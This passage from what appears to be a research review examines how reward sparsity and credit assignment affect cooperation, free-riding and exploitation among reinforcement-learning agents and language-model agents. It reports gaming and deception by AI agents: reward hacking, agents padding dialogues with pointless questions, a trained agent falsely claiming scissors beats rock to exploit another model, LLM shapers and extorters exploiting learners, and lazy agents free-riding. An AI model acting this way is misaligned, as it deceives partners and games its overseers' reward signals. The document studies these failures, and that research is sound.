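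Adding each agent's own last action to its observations allowed agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method to learn to share the key. This method makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns. The more elaborate methods still failed. Even the successful agents varied greatly from run to run, and the researchers reduced this variation by adding a separate term to the learning rule for the collective reward, which depends on a partner whose policy is also changing. The version of this correction that used only the agent's own policy was the most stable, but it requires a reward that designers can split into individual and collective parts.

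The researchers also changed the rewards for the agents that could see their last action, which is the closest evidence here on the proposed mechanism:

- An additional point for dropping the key after opening the door made the team learn faster.
- A penalty for every step an agent kept the key after opening its door led agents to avoid the key altogether. At 0.5 points or more per step, a single step of delay could cancel the reward for opening the door.
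- Small random rewards around the usual ones, which shrank as training went on, greatly reduced success.
- Removing the collective reward ended the sharing, and removing the individual reward severely reduced it.

Rewarding the helpful act promptly improved results, while adding random rewards did harm. This fits the view that frequent rewards are useful when they help an agent learn the value of its own work. But the changes also altered what was rewarded, and agents in this task save no effort by keeping the key. The results show that poor credit assignment can prevent cooperation even when agents have no incentive to shirk. They cannot show how agents would weigh a late shared reward against an immediate private loss, and the main measure was success with training partners.

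### Giving each agent credit for its own work

Individual rewards can remove the incentive to shirk. In the original example, an agent whose partner works receives 0.75 points for working and 0.80 for shirking. A bonus of 0.10 for working would raise the first payoff to 0.85. Any bonus above 0.05 would be enough, provided the agent can't earn it without working. If the designer later gradually reduced the bonus to zero, shirking would again have the higher payoff, and agents that were still learning could return to it.

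Deciding which agents deserve credit is laborious, so *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do it. The method, LLM-guided Credit Assignment (LCA), starts with a sparse team reward and describes the task's key steps using the few events that earn or lose points in a sample episode. The language model then compares pairs of states from one agent's point of view and judges whether that agent's action helped the team.

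If one agent helps while another makes a mistake, individual rankings can credit the first and penalise the second, which a ranking of the team's overall progress cannot do. From these rankings, LCA trains a scoring function $\sigma^i$ for each agent, or one for all the agents with the same role. When agent $i$'s observation changes from $o^i$ to $o'^i$, it receives

$$r_i = \sigma^i(o'^i)-\sigma^i(o^i).$$

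If the language model ranks a pair of states inconsistently, the states' scores move closer together and the reward shrinks towards zero, which limits the damage from unreliable rankings. Lin and colleagues report faster learning and higher returns than with hand-written individual rewards, even when smaller language models supply the rankings.

The formula resembles potential-based shaping, which preserves a game's equilibria. If LCA's rewards were exactly potential-based and were added to the task reward, they could make good work easier to learn but could not remove a free-riding equilibrium. But LCA leaves out the discount factor and gives no reward to an agent that stands still, even if a teammate's move changes the agent's score. Its rewards may therefore improve or worsen the incentives.

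Lin and colleagues also designed the language model's instructions to discourage laziness. In one task, two agents must operate separate switches to unlock a door. If each keeps changing its plan in response to the other's last move, they can get stuck, or one may compensate for a partner that does too little. The language model must therefore assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team, and must judge the agent's own action on that basis.

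This assumption makes sense for teammates that learn together and receive the same kind of guidance. It could hurt an agent paired with a new partner that shirks, because the agent has had little encouragement to take over the missing work. SRPO agents instead train for a partner that may do less than usual. A useful comparison would pair each kind of agent with the same idle partner in a task that one agent can finish alone.

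## Partners who take advantage

An idle cook can exploit a hard-working partner only because work lowers the worker's own reward. Many agents, such as two negotiators or two drivers, have separate rewards from the start, so each may be able to gain at the other's expense. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) states that an agent that learns only from its own reward in such games must keep up cooperation, resist exploitation and draw cooperation from a partner that would otherwise defect. How often the agent receives reward can affect its ability to do all three.

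### The prisoner's dilemma and reciprocity

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows a common set of payoffs, with the agent's listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects), so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and earn 1 each. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to get 5 instead of 3, and fear is the wish to avoid getting 0.

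When the same players meet repeatedly, an agent can make its cooperation depend on its partner's. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 300 points with a cooperative partner and nothing with a partner that always defects, which earns 500. The defecting partner exploits the agent, gaining 200 points while the agent loses 300. Against a tit-for-tat agent, which earns 99 points, the same partner earns only 104, less than the 300 it would have earned by cooperating.

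### Scarce apples and infrequent payment

Rewards can be rare because there is little to collect, or because agents only occasionally find out how much they have collected. Scarcity changes what agents can gain by harming each other, while infrequent feedback mainly changes what they can learn.

Leibo and colleagues studied scarcity in a game called Gathering. Two agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a set time. An agent that hits its rival twice with a beam removes it from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples for itself.

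After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back very quickly, an agent gained nothing by removing a rival, because it could not collect all the apples anyway.

Scarce resources and infrequent rewards can have different effects on an agent's incentive to remove a rival. Suppose each agent can collect at most two apples every 10 steps. If only two apples grow in that time, the agents get one each, and removing the rival doubles an agent's harvest. If four grow, both agents already collect as many as they can, so removing the rival gains nothing. This remains true if the agents receive their points only every 50 steps, even though rewards are then less frequent.

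The Gathering result is weak evidence about sparse feedback because slower growth changed the agents' incentives as well as giving them fewer rewards to learn from. The experiment does not fully separate these effects, but the change in incentives is enough to explain the aggression.

Sometimes "sparse" refers to how much information the feedback contains. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write and revise programs that played Gathering and Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. After each version, the model received either the average reward alone ("sparse") or the reward plus measures such as equality and how long the apples lasted ("dense"). In Cleanup, the total reward per step was 1.79 with sparse feedback and 2.75 with dense feedback for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.14 and 1.37 respectively for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Gathering,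 the two kinds of feedback gave similar results.

Gallego explains that the average reward in Cleanup can be just as low with too many cleaners as with too few. Low equality suggests too many, since the cleaners give up reward while others pick the apples. But both kinds of feedback arrived equally often, and all ten players ran the same program, so the experiment tested neither reward frequency nor exploitation.

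### When retaliation comes too late

Retaliation deters an agent only if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent gives to a payoff one round later. Cooperating throughout is at least as good as defecting if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \geq 0.5$.

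Learning agents usually discount by time step, often with $\gamma = 0.99$. If a round takes $k$ steps, then $\delta = 0.99^k$. With 10-step rounds, $\delta$ is 0.90 and the threat of retaliation deters defection. With 100-step rounds, $\delta$ falls to 0.37 and defecting earns more reward. The threat stops working when rounds are longer than about 69 steps. A designer can restore it for longer rounds by raising $\gamma$, since $\gamma = 0.999$ moves the limit to about 690 steps.

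More patient agents are not always more cooperative, though. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor were more aggressive, probably because removing a rival yields more apples only later. Heavy discounting weakens whichever behaviour is rewarded later, which in Gathering is defection.

The 69-step limit also assumes that the rounds are far apart. If the players instead meet every 10 steps but receive their points every 100 steps, for ten rounds at once, the outcome depends on whether the partner can see the agent's moves.

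If the partner can retaliate, it does so in the next round. The best time for the agent to defect is just before a reward, when defecting gains it 2 points. It then loses 20 points from every later reward. Even after discounting, these losses total about 11.5 points, so cooperating is still the better choice.

If the partner sees only its own rewards, the agent can defect in all ten rounds before the partner detects it. The agent gains 20 points and still loses only about 11.5, so it does better by defecting. In this example, infrequent rewards undermine cooperation only when the partner must rely on them to detect defection.

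### Judging a partner by results

Some agents do have to rely on them. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose a strategy for games where an agent cannot see what its partner does. The agent learns two policies by self-play. It learns the cooperative one from the sum of both players' rewards and the selfish one from its own reward alone. During play, it cooperates as long as its average reward stays above the threshold

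$$T = (1-\alpha)\rho_{CC} + \alpha\rho_{CD},$$

and otherwise switches to the selfish policy. Here $\rho_{CC}$ is its average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when only it cooperates, and $\alpha$ sets how lenient it is.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in the long run this agent cooperates with cooperators, and that a partner that pushes the agent's average below the threshold earns less than it would by cooperating. Such a partner can still restore cooperation by giving the agent extra reward.

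Leniency leaves some room for exploitation. With the payoffs above and $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is 2.4. A partner that defects in just under 20 per cent of rounds keeps the agent's average above 2.4 and earns almost 3.4 itself. A partner can also exploit a long record of cooperation. After 200 cooperative rounds, the agent has 600 points, and it takes 50 rounds of defection to bring its average down to 2.4.

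The proof assumes that any two cooperative policies work well together, which rules out the clashing conventions common in Overcooked. Without that assumption, a cooperative partner that circles the kitchen in the opposite direction could lower the agent's reward as much as a defector would. An agent that judges partners only by its own reward could not tell the two apart, and might stop cooperating with a partner that just follows a different convention.

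The strategy was tested in Fishery, a game where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side, where they are worth 1 point, and mature as they swim to the other, where they are worth 3. Cooperating means letting the young fish go. Agents using the strategy cooperated with partners who did this and soon stopped cooperating with those who caught everything.

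### Pong with rare penalties

Peysakhovich and Lerer also came closest to directly testing how reward frequency affects exploitation. In their version of the video game Pong, a player who scores earns 1 point and the other player loses 2, so both do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth. In "Risky" Pong, the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but the penalties are a tenth as frequent.

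The researchers compared the reward-judging strategy with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which watches the partner's actions and estimates how much the partner expects to gain each time it departs from cooperation. The table shows two measures from games of Risky and ordinary Pong. "Safety" is the agent's score against a defector minus the score a defector would get in its place, so a more negative number means more damage. "Incentive" is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting.

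| Agent | Safety, ordinary | Safety, Risky | Incentive, ordinary | Incentive, Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −18.4 | −23.6 | −12.3 | −12.8 |
| Judges by reward | −4.6 | −12.2 | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Judges by action (amTFT) | −5.2 | −3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the reward-judging agent suffered about a quarter as much damage as the agent that always cooperated. In Risky Pong, it suffered about half as much, and a partner now earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating, whereas the action-judging agent's partner still had an incentive to cooperate.

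This is direct evidence that rarer rewards can make an agent more exploitable if it uses them to judge its partner. The design resembles the lottery proposed earlier as a fair test of reward frequency, but the researchers applied it only to penalties during play. All the agents used policies learned in ordinary Pong, so the result does not show what they would have learned from rare penalties. The rarer penalties were also larger and less predictable.

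The games lasted 1,000 steps, and the proof covers only the long run, so a longer game would have given the reward-judging agent more time to notice its partner's defection. To estimate how much time it might need, suppose rewards arrive at random (a Poisson process) and defection halves their rate. The agent tracks how many times more likely its rewards are under defection than under cooperation, and it stops cooperating when this ratio reaches 20, or equivalently when its logarithm reaches $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.

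Take the time in which a cooperative partner would produce one reward on average. The waiting adds 0.5 to the score, and each reward that arrives subtracts $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the partner is defecting, only half a reward arrives on average, so the score rises by

$$0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.153.$$

Reaching the 3.0 threshold takes about as long as a cooperative partner would need to produce 20 rewards. That is about 200 steps if rewards come every 10 steps, but about 2,000 if they come every 100, so a defector could exploit the agent for an entire 1,000-step game. A lower threshold would speed up detection but make the agent punish innocent partners more often.

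An agent can respond to its rewards only if it observes them while acting, which many trained policies never do. An agent that does not see its rewards can still respond to a partner's visible actions, however rare the rewards are, if it learned to do so in training.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Ordinary training often fails to teach this. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models from several families to maximise their own reward in three games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the moves. In another, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, also let players talk.

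In each round of Trust-and-Split, both players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message and then claims some of the coins. If the claims exceed the number of coins, the players divide the coins in proportion to their claims. With ten coins, two players who always claim everything get five coins each and average 27.5 points each per round. If they tell the truth and leave all the coins to the player with the winning hand, they average 50 each.

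Models trained in the standard way became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then claimed every coin. This happened even though they received a reward after every round, so frequent reward alone does not produce reciprocity.

The researchers then tried Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how each player's actions affect the other. An action's advantage is how much better the return is than expected after that action. Standard training makes actions with a high advantage for the agent more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at round $t$, $A_t^1$, with

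$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $A_t^2$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well, training favours actions that help the partner, and if it has done badly, training favours actions that hurt the partner. The method needs the partner's rewards during training but not afterwards.

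The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperative agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

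A greedy partner lowered the cooperative agent's score by 32.4 points per round and raised its own by only 0.7 compared with cooperating, so a partner with little to gain can still do a lot of damage. When paired with an Advantage Alignment agent, the greedy partner scored less than a cooperative one would have. The Advantage Alignment agents also took some advantage of cooperative partners, scoring 134 points against unconditional cooperators' 102.7 in the game with hats, books and balls.

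Piche and colleagues also ran a more demanding test by training new agents to do well against a fixed opponent. The new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning, began to outperform it after about 50 training steps. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. New agents trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

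The method did not always work. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down.

The researchers rewarded the agent every round and did not test less frequent rewards, which could make training harder. If the agent received a single reward at the end of each game, its advantage would have the same sign in every round of that game. The reward would reflect whether the whole game went well but not when the partner had cooperated, so the agent might need many more games to learn to respond to particular moves.

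### Shaping and extortion

An agent that keeps learning from its partners gives them another way to exploit it. In opponent shaping, one player chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed this with two copies of the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. One was an ordinary learner that updated its policy after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw a running summary of play and updated only after five games, to maximise its total reward over all of them. It could learn to give up points in one game if this made the learner easier to exploit in the next.

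In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners came to defect and earned 1.00 point per round each. When an ordinary learner played a shaper, the learner earned 0.10 and the shaper 3.96. The shaper cooperated at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating altogether. It succeeded against learners with different starting tendencies. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play was not enough to produce the effect.

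Shaping can also benefit both players. In Stag Hunt, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each because 90 per cent of runs settled on the safe but worse option of hunting alone. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. All these results come from one small model and games with two possible moves.

Stopping an agent's training before release would prevent this kind of shaping, but a partner could still manipulate the agent if it adapts during play. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained an agent against many fixed strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy and adapt within the game. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by making cooperation its best option while taking the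 larger share of the reward.

### Mixed pools of partners

When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This led them to a simple training method in which learning agents play half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner they have. The fixed strategies give the agents a reason to adapt during play, which makes them open to extortion, and the other learners then push them to cooperate.

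Agents trained this way cooperated with one another under both learning algorithms tested. Agents that trained only with other learners defected, and so did agents that were told their partner's identity at the start. The second comparison suggests that varied partners alone are not enough, and that agents also need to work out who they are playing with.

The agents' cooperation with one another does not show how well they would resist a new agent trained to exploit them. This remains a serious gap because the proposed explanation depends on the agents being vulnerable to extortion during training. A test like that of Piche and colleagues, which used a new learner and a frozen opponent, would help to fill it.

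Designers can also vary rewards instead of partners. Agents trained through self-play perform poorly against strategies such as tit-for-tat. *Achieving Robustness and Generalization in MARL for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Ma, 2023) addresses this by having agents share their rewards to a randomly varying degree during self-play. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents adapted to different partners.

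### Does sparse training make agents easier to exploit?

Piche et al., Garcia Segura et al. and Weis et al. all used games that give rewards after every round, and none of them varied reward frequency. Risky Pong varied it only during play. The effect of sparse rewards during training must therefore be inferred, and it depends on what agents do if they fail to learn reciprocity.

Rare rewards could easily cause that failure. Suppose an agent compares rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 3 points, with rounds of mutual defection, worth 1. If every round gives its reward, one round of each shows the difference. If each reward is ten times as large but arrives with probability 0.1, the average difference is still 2 points, but the agent needs about 90 rounds of each before that difference is twice its standard error. Learning to retaliate is harder still, because the benefit appears only if the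 partner changes its behaviour.

Agents that learn from their own reward without discovering reciprocity usually end up defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes them hard to exploit, since a defector never gets the lowest payoff of 0. Training with sparse rewards may therefore make self-interested agents harder to exploit but worse partners.

Agents that start out cooperative, such as those trained first on a shared reward or language models that have already learned to be helpful, have to learn when to stop cooperating. If rare rewards keep them from learning this, they may go on helping partners who take advantage of them. Dense rewards could cause the same problem if agents earn them for helping any partner. For example, a cook that earns points for every onion it passes may keep supplying a partner that never shares the soup.

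In a direct test, researchers could train agents on ordinary Pong and Risky Pong from the same selfish policies, then repeat the training from cooperative ones. They would then freeze each agent, train a new partner to exploit it and record both players' returns. Testing all the agents in ordinary Pong would separate the effect of rare rewards during training from their effect during play.

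## Episode and turn rewards for language-model agents

When language models talk to each other or solve a problem together, each message, or turn, is an action and the whole conversation is an episode. A designer can give one reward for the final outcome, which is sparse, or a reward for every turn, which is dense. These models can usually do part of the task before training with rewards starts, so they rely less on chance to reach their first success. The designer still has to work out which messages contributed to the outcome.

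### Spreading one outcome over many turns

*Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which several models take turns writing and the whole exchange earns a single reward $R$ for success or failure. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agents attempt the same question several times. It then compares each attempt $i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

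In the simplest version, every turn in the attempt receives this advantage, whichever agent wrote it. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every turn in a successful attempt then gets an advantage of +1, and every turn in a failed one gets −1. If one agent solves the problem while the other sends a blank message, training makes the blank message more likely too.

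Blank messages also appear in failed attempts, so much of this error cancels over time. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) show in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a shared reward gives each agent the right update on average, but chance variation in the other agents' behavior adds noise. In their experiment with nine agents, the agents learned faster from a signal that better isolated each one's contribution.

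There are several ways to estimate these contributions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's outcome with the outcome when one agent is removed. This method often improved mathematical reasoning, though the gains varied between models and datasets. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) has a coach model score every action from 0 to 10. If an agent reports a missing file, the coach gives the low score to the agent that should have produced the file.

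### Lazy agents in mathematical reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that outcome reward can leave one agent doing almost nothing. They studied *ReMA* (2025), a framework in which a planning agent gives instructions and a reasoning agent carries them out. In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent sent a blank message, then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

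To measure laziness, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message and checked how much the probabilities for the next message changed. A small change meant the message had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. Influence is an imperfect measure of useful work, since a misleading message can have a large effect on the next message and a correct check may have very little.

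Neither agent was individually penalized for working, so the lazy one gained nothing at its partner's expense. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the laziness to ReMA's training objective, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the conversation. If a successful attempt has an advantage of +1, each turn gets an update of 0.5 in a two-turn conversation but 0.25 in a four-turn one. Conversations with blank or copied messages were shorter during the first 20 training steps, so when they succeeded, each turn received a larger update.

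This explanation is incomplete because the division also enlarges the updates from short failures. The paper claims that short failures are penalised less, but an advantage of −1 would give updates of −0.5 per turn in the short conversation and −0.25 in the long one. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, these effects cancel on average. The division favours short conversations overall only if they succeed more often than the rest of the group. That could happen early in training, since models can lose track of a problem over several messages.

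The remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two turn-level rewards, each with a weight of 0.1. One depends on a message's influence, averaged over similar messages from other attempts. The other rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on seven mathematics benchmarks.

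| Model size | One trained agent | Two agents, prompted only | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Two agents did worse than one under ReMA but better than one under Dr. MAMR. Restoring the division lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 7.5 points on the four benchmarks tested, and removing the influence reward lowered it by 1.8 to 10 points. These results support both changes, but they measure accuracy rather than laziness and have no error ranges. A 6.7-point drop on AIME24 is only two of its 30 problems. Dr. MAMR also used examples prepared with GPT-4o to teach its agents to restart, which may account for some of the gain.

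All these agents worked with their training partners. A reasoning agent that copies its planner would presumably do badly with a planner that only delegates, but the study did not test this. Qu and colleagues tested language models with an unfamiliar partner but did not vary reward frequency.

### Rewarding each utterance in Sotopia-RL

A conversation between people with different goals is harder to score than a mathematical answer because there is no correct answer to check it against. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in SOTOPIA, an environment where two models role-play social situations. For example, one character may want to persuade a friend to watch a comedy. At the end, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its private goal.

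Yu and colleagues turned this final score into a reward for each utterance. They gave GPT-4o complete conversations between two copies of itself and had it rate how much each utterance contributed, from 0 to 1. They then multiplied this rating by the final score, so an utterance rated 0.5 in a conversation that scored 9 earned a reward of 4.5. The full method computes three such rewards, for achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, then puts them on a common scale and averages them.

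The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these values from the conversation so far. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations (behaviour cloning). It then trained on single utterances, using the reward model's predictions as rewards.

Four versions used only the goal score but distributed it differently. With the cloned model as partner, they scored as follows on the 14 hardest scenarios:

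- Giving every utterance the full final score: 5.61.
- Giving the full score to one selected utterance: 6.64.
- Dividing the score among the utterances: 6.74.
- Rating each utterance separately: 7.21.

The cloned model scored 6.76 before this training, and the full method reached 7.81. Copying the final score to every utterance made the agent worse, even though it received a reward every time it spoke. Rewarding a single utterance did less harm. This is direct evidence that more frequent rewards are not enough if they don't distinguish useful utterances from useless ones.

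Another comparison supports this. The agent scored 6.69 when the judge rated each utterance without seeing how the conversation ended, and 7.81 when the judge saw the whole conversation. The agent received rewards equally often in both cases.

The score of 5.61 may underestimate how well ordinary outcome training works, because Yu and colleagues trained on isolated utterances with predicted rewards, so the agent never learned directly from how its own conversations ended. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) comes closer to a true outcome reward by training the same base model through self-play in SOTOPIA and rewarding each participant at the end of the conversation. A fair comparison would test both kinds of agent with the same unfamiliar partners.

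### Sotopia-RL with other partners

Yu and colleagues did change the partner for three of their agents. The table shows the goal scores, again on the hardest scenarios. With the cloned model, the full method scored slightly lower here than in the main comparison.

| Partner | Cloning only | Utterance rewards, goal only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
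| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The full method beat cloning with every partner, though only narrowly with Claude. The agent rewarded only for its goal lost its advantage with DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model. Utterance-level reward alone therefore did not always improve performance with new partners, and the additional measures seem to have helped. The table omits the agent trained on copied final scores, so it cannot show whether outcome or utterance rewards produce more robust agents.

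Results with newer partners weaken the case further. *SocialRL* (2026) reports that Sotopia-RL scored 6.92 with a Qwen2.5-7B partner, compared with 5.17 for behaviour cloning. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, cloning scored higher, at 5.11 compared with 4.34 for Sotopia-RL. That difference is only about twice the reported standard deviations, but it shows that success with one partner may not carry over to another.

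These goal scores cover only the agent, so they cannot show whether it exploited its partner, as it may by misleading them in a negotiation to score higher. Relationship scores rose from 2.49 with cloning to 3.41 with the full method, which suggests that the agent was not simply winning at its partner's expense. But a partner who never notices being misled might also be happy with the relationship.

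### The missing comparison in 2026

No 2026 study found so far cleanly compares outcome rewards with turn rewards and then tests the trained agents with new partners. The closest studies each do part of this.

*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) compares outcome-only reward with a hybrid that also rewards the process. In a team using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, outcome-only training raised final classification accuracy from 0.314 to 0.786. However, the supervising agent's accuracy in choosing specialists fell from 0.186 to 0.114, and the team's score for identifying evidence fell from 0.353 to 0.184. This weaker division of labour could cause trouble with a new specialist, but these results do not measure that.

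*MIMESIS* (2026) tests performance with new partners more directly. It trains agents in conversation with a simulated user. Adding a teacher model that supervised the agent word by word improved results with all nine user models the agent had not trained with. This is encouraging evidence for dense feedback, but the teacher also saw coaching that the agent did not, so the improvement may have come from better information rather than more frequent feedback.

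### Can agents game turn rewards?

When a model scores every turn, agents have many chances to learn what scores well instead of what helps the team. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) describes agents that ask pointless repeated questions to prolong a conversation. Zhang and colleagues also added scores from a separate model that judges steps in mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking, in which agents earn reward without doing the task well.

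The collapse is weak evidence of gaming. The paper's formula adds the score to the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, not to the reward. GRPO ignores further increases once this ratio passes a limit. A high score could therefore stop GRPO from reinforcing good turns while still letting it discourage turns in failed attempts. That alone might cause a collapse. ReMA also collapsed without these scores, after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 with the smaller one.

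Sotopia-RL gives mixed evidence on whether its gains depend on the judge. Its gains over behavior cloning held up with five different language models as judges, so the agent had not merely learned GPT-4o's preferences. Human raters scored it 0.48 points above an earlier method, SOTOPIA-π, while GPT-4o scored it 0.97 points above. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. The human comparison used just 28 conversations per method.

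The agent's average utterance also grew from 37 words after cloning to 77 after full training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that model judges can favour long answers, so changing judges may not remove the bias. Across all scenarios, the agent became worse at keeping secrets, which the reward did not include. It scored −0.61 on a scale from −10 to 0, compared with −0.09 after cloning.

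Designers can learn turn rewards from final outcomes instead of having a judge score each turn. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses this approach and reports that agents learn better in tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation. The learned rewards are still estimates, and an agent might exploit their errors.

Agents can also game outcome rewards. In SOTOPIA, a model also judges the final outcome, and an agent can exploit either a judge or a predictable training partner. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little earned higher training rewards but became worse at the actual task. More varied replies reduced the problem. In contrast, an agent in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) trained with only one simulated user and performed about equally well with several.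 Tests with new judges and new partners can help reveal gaming under either kind of reward.

### What carries over from grid games

Language models differ most clearly from untrained policies in exploration. In the earlier illustration, two untrained cooks completed a task once in 2,500 episodes, so only about 0.3 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. If two language models each do their half correctly 80 per cent of the time, they succeed in 64 per cent of attempts, and about 97 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures. The large losses that sparse reward caused in some kitchens are therefore a poor guide to its effect on tasks that models can already do.

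Exploration still matters on harder tasks. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' pair of 7-billion-parameter models solved only two of the 30 AIME24 problems. Credit assignment remains difficult even when success is common, as the lazy reasoning agents show. Piche and colleagues also found that frequent reward is not enough to make language models cooperative.

It is less clear how far the problem of conventions carries over to language models. They share a language and much of their training data, which may make them more compatible with unfamiliar partners than agents trained from scratch. In Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed two models that averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points when playing with copies of themselves. The mixed teams scored between the two, whereas traditional agents often do far worse with unfamiliar partners. This evidence is preliminary, and the models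 had not been trained together, so they had no chance to develop private conventions.

Joint training can create that dependence. *TeamTR* (2026) replaced the smallest model in a trained team with a larger one, and performance on AIME24 immediately fell by 18 per cent. Adjusting the new model on 500 sample contexts before it joined largely prevented the drop. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that leading models that had not been trained together also struggled to coordinate, even in very simple games. They attribute this largely to the models' poor understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what the partner believes.

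## Deciding whether agents are ready to meet new partners

No published experiment seems to have tested a complete release procedure for cooperative agents. Experiments support several of the steps, but designers have to work out the order by reasoning. The checks that take the least effort should come first, and designers should confirm that agents can do the task before testing how they behave with new partners.

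### List the partners and what they want

The designer should first write down who the agent will work with and what each partner gains or loses. For a robot that makes soup, the list might include a family that wants dinner, another company's robot that puts more weight on speed, and a hired cook who earns the same wage regardless of how much soup they make. The family shares the robot's goal, but the other robot may gain by making it wait, and the cook may gain by letting it do the work.

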